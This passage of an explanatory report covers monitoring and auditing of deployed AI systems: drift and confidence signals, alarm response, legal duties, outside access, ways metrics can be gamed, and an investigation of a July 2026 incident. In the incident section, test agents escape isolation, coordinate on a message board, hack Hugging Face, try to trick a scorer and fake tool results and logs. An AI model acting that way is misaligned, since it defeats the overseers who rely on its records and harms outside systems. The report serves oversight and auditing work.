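| Input drift, steady confidence | New requests that the model handles well, or overconfidence on unfamiliar ones | Grade a sample of the new requests |
| Input drift, lower confidence | Unfamiliar requests or corrupted data | Read the low-confidence inputs and check their format |
| Steady inputs, longer responses | Edited prompt, new model version or higher reasoning setting | Update log and reasoning token counts |
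| Steady inputs, different outputs | An update, or a change in the inputs that the drift measure misses | Fixed prompt set, then recent examples |
| Steady inputs, lower confidence on every topic | New or compressed model | Log probabilities on fixed prompts |
| Steady token counts, higher latency | Busy servers, different hardware or a slow tool | Time spent in each stage |
| Shorter responses, lower latency | Less reasoning, a new output limit or another model | Grades on difficult tasks |
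| More tool calls, same kinds of task | A loop, a failing tool or a change in the agent's instructions | Repeated calls and tool errors |
| Lower grades from a model judge, all else steady | A changed judge, or worse answers that the other signals miss | Run the judge again on old answers that people have graded |
| More overrides or complaints, all else steady | Concept drift, a fault in a small slice or stricter staff | Compare recent answers with current rules |
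| Many unrelated metrics change in the same minute | Logging or pipeline fault | Record counts and missing fields |

A steady drift signal is weak evidence that inputs have not changed when the drift measure is coarse. For example, a shop that tracks only the language and length of questions will record steady inputs even if customers have started asking about a product recall.

### Matching the response to the evidence

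Some responses are cheap and easy to reverse, so they need less evidence than others.

| Response | Evidence that supports it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Watch | A small change in one proxy signal, with a plausible harmless cause | Staff may forget about it unless they set a date to look again |
| Sample more | Several proxy signals have moved, but nobody knows whether answers are worse | Harm can continue while staff grade answers |
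| Route to people | Signs of errors in a group of requests that software can identify | Reviewers can handle only so many cases |
| Roll back | The trouble began with an update, and the old version does better on the same cases | It won't help if the world has changed, and a provider may have withdrawn the old version |
| Suspend | Serious harm is plausible, and staff can't confine it to certain requests | People need another way to do the work |
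| Retrain | Recent labelled cases show that the model has learned an outdated pattern, and the new data are sound | It is slow and can introduce new errors |

An operator can act before being sure there is a fault. When the refund rate reaches 6.5%, the assistant offers 91 refunds a day, and having a person approve them all costs £182 at £2 each. A real fault costs about £1,800 a day. If reviewers would catch the wrong refunds, temporary approval is worth the cost once the chance of a fault exceeds about 10%. Retraining on such weak evidence would be a mistake, because if a prompt edit caused the fault, the new model will have the same faulty instructions.

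### Who can act, and whether anyone responds

According to Naveed and colleagues, software now does much of the work of detecting problems, but investigating and responding to them still depends heavily on people. They argue that monitoring works only if an organisation has assigned responsibility, has set out how to escalate a problem and can act on what it finds.

The person on duty needs authority to take the quick, reversible steps at any hour, including sending cases to people, rolling the system back or suspending it. Decisions to retrain a model or withdraw it permanently can wait for a wider group. For hospitals, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* says that finding the cause of an alarm and deciding how to respond require the model's developer, clinicians, IT staff and statisticians to work closely together. Wong and colleagues say health systems have a responsibility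 to be able to assess AI alerts quickly and turn them off.

Frontline staff also need an easy way to report problems, since nurses' reports led to Michigan's pause. Finlayson and colleagues recommend acknowledging reported concerns and, where appropriate, telling the people who raised them what action followed.

An organisation can rehearse its response to an alarm. Morgan (2026) proposes stress tests to check whether escalation procedures start when they should and whether people intervene. The proposal is conceptual, and Morgan hasn't tested it on a deployed system.

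Even a well-designed procedure fails if staff have stopped reading the alarms. *From Integrated Care to Learning Systems* concludes from the Epic model that staff soon ignore an alert that fires too often. Leest and colleagues report that engineers who monitor models have the same problem when thresholds are badly set. This is plausible, but these sources contain few measurements of it. The University of Michigan says the 24-hospital study didn't quantify alert fatigue, so the study can't show how many alerts a nurse can receive before responding less often.

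There is some evidence that prompt responses matter. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a study of another sepsis model, TREWS, covering over 590,000 patient encounters. When clinicians acted on an alert within three hours, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower than when they didn't address it. Part of the difference may be because clinicians respond faster to patients whose illness is easier to recognise and treat.

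An operator can measure alarm fatigue by recording how long its staff take to open each alarm, how many they close without looking at the data and how many lead to action. If a monitor detects 90% of faults but staff investigate only half its alarms, the operator catches about 45% of faults. The operator can also plant an occasional harmless test fault to check whether anyone responds.

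## Using telemetry for outside oversight

An operator's staff see its alarms first, and often nobody else sees them. Regulators, auditors and customers depend on what the operator records and what it shares, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

### What the law requires

As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act sets detailed duties for high-risk systems and divides them between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

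| Article | Who | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it automatically logs events relevant to risks, substantial modifications and later monitoring |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system according to the provider's instructions, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use and report if the system seems to present a risk |
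| 72 | Provider | Carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on performance throughout the system's life |
| 73 | Provider | Report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for a death or serious disruption of critical infrastructure |

Six months can be too short when outcomes take a year to arrive.

The amendment that postponed the high-risk duties took effect on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*, on 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter from the other three articles, but they also concern high-risk systems, so they will probably matter little before those dates. The law firm Osborne Clarke has published the whole Act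 with the changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

The preamble to the amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the need for change partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. It also explains two changes that affect monitoring. The first narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps decide whether a system is high-risk, to exclude software that its provider intends only for convenience, service efficiency or similar purposes. The second lets more organisations process sensitive personal data, where strictly necessary, to detect and correct bias. A hospital that uses a high-risk system could therefore have a legal basis for comparing the system's accuracy across ethnic groups. The original Act gave that basis only to providers.

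Since July 2025, the EU has had a separate, voluntary code of practice for powerful general-purpose models. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to monitor their models after release, give independent evaluators free access for that purpose, and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

In the United States, the duties depend on the industry and the state. In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in use, including how to detect drift, but the request didn't require anyone to take measurements. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, bank regulators asked banks to compare a model's forecasts with outcomes. Because some outcomes take years, they also asked for early-warning measures soon after a model enters use. They described frequent overrides by staff as a sign that the model may need revision.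 Regulators can replace guidance without new legislation, so banks need to check which version applies.

California's law on frontier models (the most powerful general-purpose models) took effect in January 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments for models they use internally, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act, which requires reports within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq.

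The table shows how far these texts name the four signals.

| Text | Drift | Confidence | Latency | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Left to the provider | Left to the provider | Left to the provider | Technical documentation must describe changes |
| EU code of practice | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Developers revise their reports on a model |
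| FDA request for comments | Named, as a question | No requirement | No requirement | Covered by separate guidance on planned changes |
| US bank guidance of 2011 | Changes in markets and customers, with no set metric | Left to the bank | Left to the bank | A list of models must say when each was last updated |
| California and New York laws | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Left to the developer | Developers publish material changes to their safety frameworks |

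None of them sets a limit for PSI, calibration error or p99 latency. A single limit would make little sense for both a credit model and a surgical robot. But when providers choose their own metrics, a regulator can't easily compare one provider with another, and each provider can choose the metric that makes its system look best.

Some vendors sell software that they say turns telemetry into legal evidence. Naik and colleagues, who make Traccia, say its hashed records correspond to Articles 12 and 19 and several other parts of the AI Act. Hashes can't show that a record was accurate when it was created or that no records are missing.

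### Three forms of access

An outsider can receive periodic summaries, ask for logs, or watch the system as it runs. Each form suits different questions.

Periodic summaries take little work to produce and expose few personal details or trade secrets. A small regulator can read a four-page report from each of 50 companies every quarter. But the regulator can't tell from a reported accuracy of 95% how the company chose the cases, who graded them or how accuracy varied between groups. Summaries also arrive too late to stop a fault that began the week after the last one.

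With the logs, an auditor can recalculate the figures and examine individual cases, but the auditor has to know what to ask for and the operator has to have kept it. If the operator also chooses which records to send, the sample may be unrepresentative even when nobody intends to mislead. It is safer for the operator to supply a full list of record numbers and let the auditor pick from it at random.

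A live feed can expose a fault while there is time to limit the harm, but someone has to watch it. If 50 companies each sent a regulator a feed like the clothing shop's, with 200 metrics and two false alarms a day, the regulator would get 100 false alarms a day and need about 50 hours to investigate them. A feed limited to a few serious events, such as unapproved payments or disabled safety controls, would be more manageable.

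Evaluators who work inside the company can follow up an alarm by talking to the engineers who received it. In September 2026, the news agency ANI reported that Anthropic had committed to embedded third-party evaluators and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged to match this. Such evaluators are a much stronger check if the terms let them publish without approval and choose which records to examine, rather than work from a prepared set. They may also become reluctant to criticise people they work beside every day, particularly if the company can end the arrangement.

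Companies' objections to sharing data are partly justified. Conversations contain private information, and even records without text can give away trade secrets, such as how much computation a model uses. Outsiders who hold copies give thieves another target. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information in either incident.

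Letting auditors read the records on the company's premises reduces this risk, because the data never leave. Auditors can also start by checking latency and version numbers in records that contain no text, then request full conversations only for a random sample. Accuracy is harder to check this way, since a grader usually has to read the question and the answer.

Regulators' capacity is a harder problem. The EU amendment expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office also needs staff who can read the logs.

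### When a metric becomes a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Engineers have no reason to distort a drift score that they use only to find faults. But if a high score brings an investigation or a fine, they may try to lower it without improving the system.

Suppose a regulator investigates any lender whose PSI for applicants' income is above 0.1. One lender's current applicants are split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% across four income bands. The lender chooses both the bands and the reference window used to calculate the PSI.

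| Reference window | Bands | Reference shares | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | Four | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.23 |
| Last year | Two | 50%, 50% | 0.17 |
| Last quarter | Four | 35%, 30%, 20%, 15% | 0.03 |

The applicants are the same in every row. The lender could defend the last choice by saying that recent data are more relevant, and it would avoid the investigation.

A provider can also meet an average accuracy requirement while its model performs poorly for some users. Suppose a medical model must be at least 90% accurate. It is right in 95% of 9,000 cases at two large hospitals and in 60% of 1,000 cases at a small one, so it passes with an overall accuracy of 91.5%. If the provider then adds 5,000 easy cases from a screening programme, with 99% accuracy, the overall figure rises to 94%, even though the model is still wrong in 40% of cases at the small hospital.

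Confidence is even easier to inflate. The scan model described earlier had 84% confidence in its first choice. Setting the temperature to 0.5 raises that to 98% without changing any diagnosis. If the rules sent every case below 90% confidence to a doctor, a doctor would no longer see this one. A provider could make this change by accident, for example by fitting the temperature on cases that were too easy.

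Limits on the other signals can also reward the wrong behaviour. A company can meet a latency target by making its model reason less, and it can reduce its number of updates by putting twelve changes into one release, which makes a fault harder to trace.

Regulators can reduce these distortions by fixing the reference window, bands and slices before the data arrive. They can also combine measures that are hard to game at the same time. Inflating confidence scores, for example, raises average confidence but usually worsens the Brier score on an independently graded sample. Keeping some tests secret makes them harder to prepare for, but also makes it harder for a company to know in advance whether it complies.

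### Checks an auditor can run

An auditor can test the records themselves before relying on any metric that the company calculated from them.

| Check | Faults it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Compare the number of logged requests with bills or network records | Missing records |
| Pick events from an independent source and look for them in the log | Gaps and selective disclosure |
| Compare timestamps with another organisation's records | Wrong clocks and backdated entries |
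| Recalculate reported metrics with other baselines, bins and slices | Favourable choices |
| Have outside experts grade a random sample, including confident answers | Poor accuracy or calibration |
| Run the recorded model version again on stored inputs | Wrong version numbers |
| Send harmless test cases without warning the staff on duty | Broken logging or alarms |
| Follow old alarms to the decisions that people made | Alarms that nobody acted on |

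The independent source matters most for the second check. To audit the clothing shop's assistant, an auditor could take 100 refunds from the payment company's records and look for each one in the shop's log. If the log were missing 2% of refunds at random, the auditor would have an 87% chance of finding at least one of them. A sample drawn from the shop's own log could not reveal a missing refund, because it would include only refunds that were logged.

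Random sampling is unlikely to catch a company that deletes only its 20 worst records out of a million. A chain of hashes can help, because the software uses each record's hash to calculate the next one, and deleting a record breaks the chain from that point on. The company could still hide a deletion by rebuilding the chain, unless it had already given an outsider the latest hash. Sending the latest hash to the auditor every evening takes almost no effort and doesn't disclose the records. The chain can't reveal a request that the software never logged.

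Grading a sample also has limits. If experts find no errors in 300 randomly chosen answers, the error rate is probably below 1%. But an assistant that handles 10,000 conversations a week could still make almost 100 errors a week, some of which may be serious.

### The investigation of the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked for an outside analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and described their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

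| Evidence | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70,000 messages and files from a shared message board | About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were communicating | Some communication took place elsewhere |
| About 1,300 transcripts, with the agents' written reasoning | About 700 agents joined the attack | Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity |
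| Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers | How OpenAI had assembled the data | The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves |

The reasoning in the transcripts helped explain why the agents joined the attack. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Token counts and latency could not have shown this. But the investigators couldn't question the model behind about 95% of the activity, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

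#### Were the records complete?

At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They tested this selection by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the selection covered roughly 30% of the activity, so a report based on it alone could have missed most of what happened.

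OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They already had some of these transcripts. In a new sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six more. METR concludes that the agents in its data were responsible for well over 95% of relevant activity on the board. The sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim, since 99 matches out of 100 are compatible with a true share of about 94.5%. The sample also can't measure communication outside the board, because all 100 messages were posted on it.

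The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators estimated these from moments when an agent had seen the correct time, for example by checking the date on its computer. To test the estimates, they hid about 139,000 known times and tried to recover them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. They also checked their estimates for 20 actions against exact times from OpenAI. This work would have been unnecessary if OpenAI had stored the time of every action with the transcripts.

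#### Could the agents falsify their own logs?

Agents deliberately faked tool results in at least 96 transcripts. They had read a paper about the test and believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. This is an example of Goodhart's law, since the agents tried to falsify a record merely because they expected it to affect their score.

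All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. It saw no sign that agents had rewritten earlier entries, but it couldn't rule out subtler changes. Agents edited some logs they could access, but the investigators read transcripts produced by a separate system. An auditor should therefore prefer records from systems the agent can't write to, and compare two independent records of the same action where both exist.

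#### Who read the transcripts?

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had accounted for about 5% of the activity in the incident. They used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The agents made errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data for one chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were assessing. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

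METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed one. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong objected that relying on a model's analysis would fail if the models really were working together against their overseers. The risk would be lower if another developer's model repeated part of the analysis and people read a random sample of transcripts, but these checks would add to the cost.

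#### How independent was it?

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment and says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where noted in the report.

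Some LessWrong readers argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls, but it stands by its conclusions. The criticism seems strongest on scope. The tests of completeness give good reason to trust the account of what the agents did, but the report can't confirm that OpenAI has fixed the causes, because the investigators had agreed not to examine that. According to The Decoder, METR had called before the investigation for companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings.

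#### What happened to the alarms?

How staff had responded to earlier warnings was also outside the investigation. OpenAI describes the main alerts in its own technical report.

| Alert | What set it off | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Unusual network activity | Staff traced it to the hacking test and its message board, but advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | The failure of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
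| 19 July | Unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and, the next day, connected them with Hugging Face |

The agents had broken into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Staff had found the message board on 27 June, but the people in charge of incident response hadn't understood its significance.

OpenAI says that its current monitor, which examines agents' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is the company's own retrospective estimate. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. An outside evaluator could check whether they do by comparing the times of alerts with the times of pauses.

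The two companies also needed each other's records to understand what had happened. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 20 July, OpenAI found login credentials among files that its agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.
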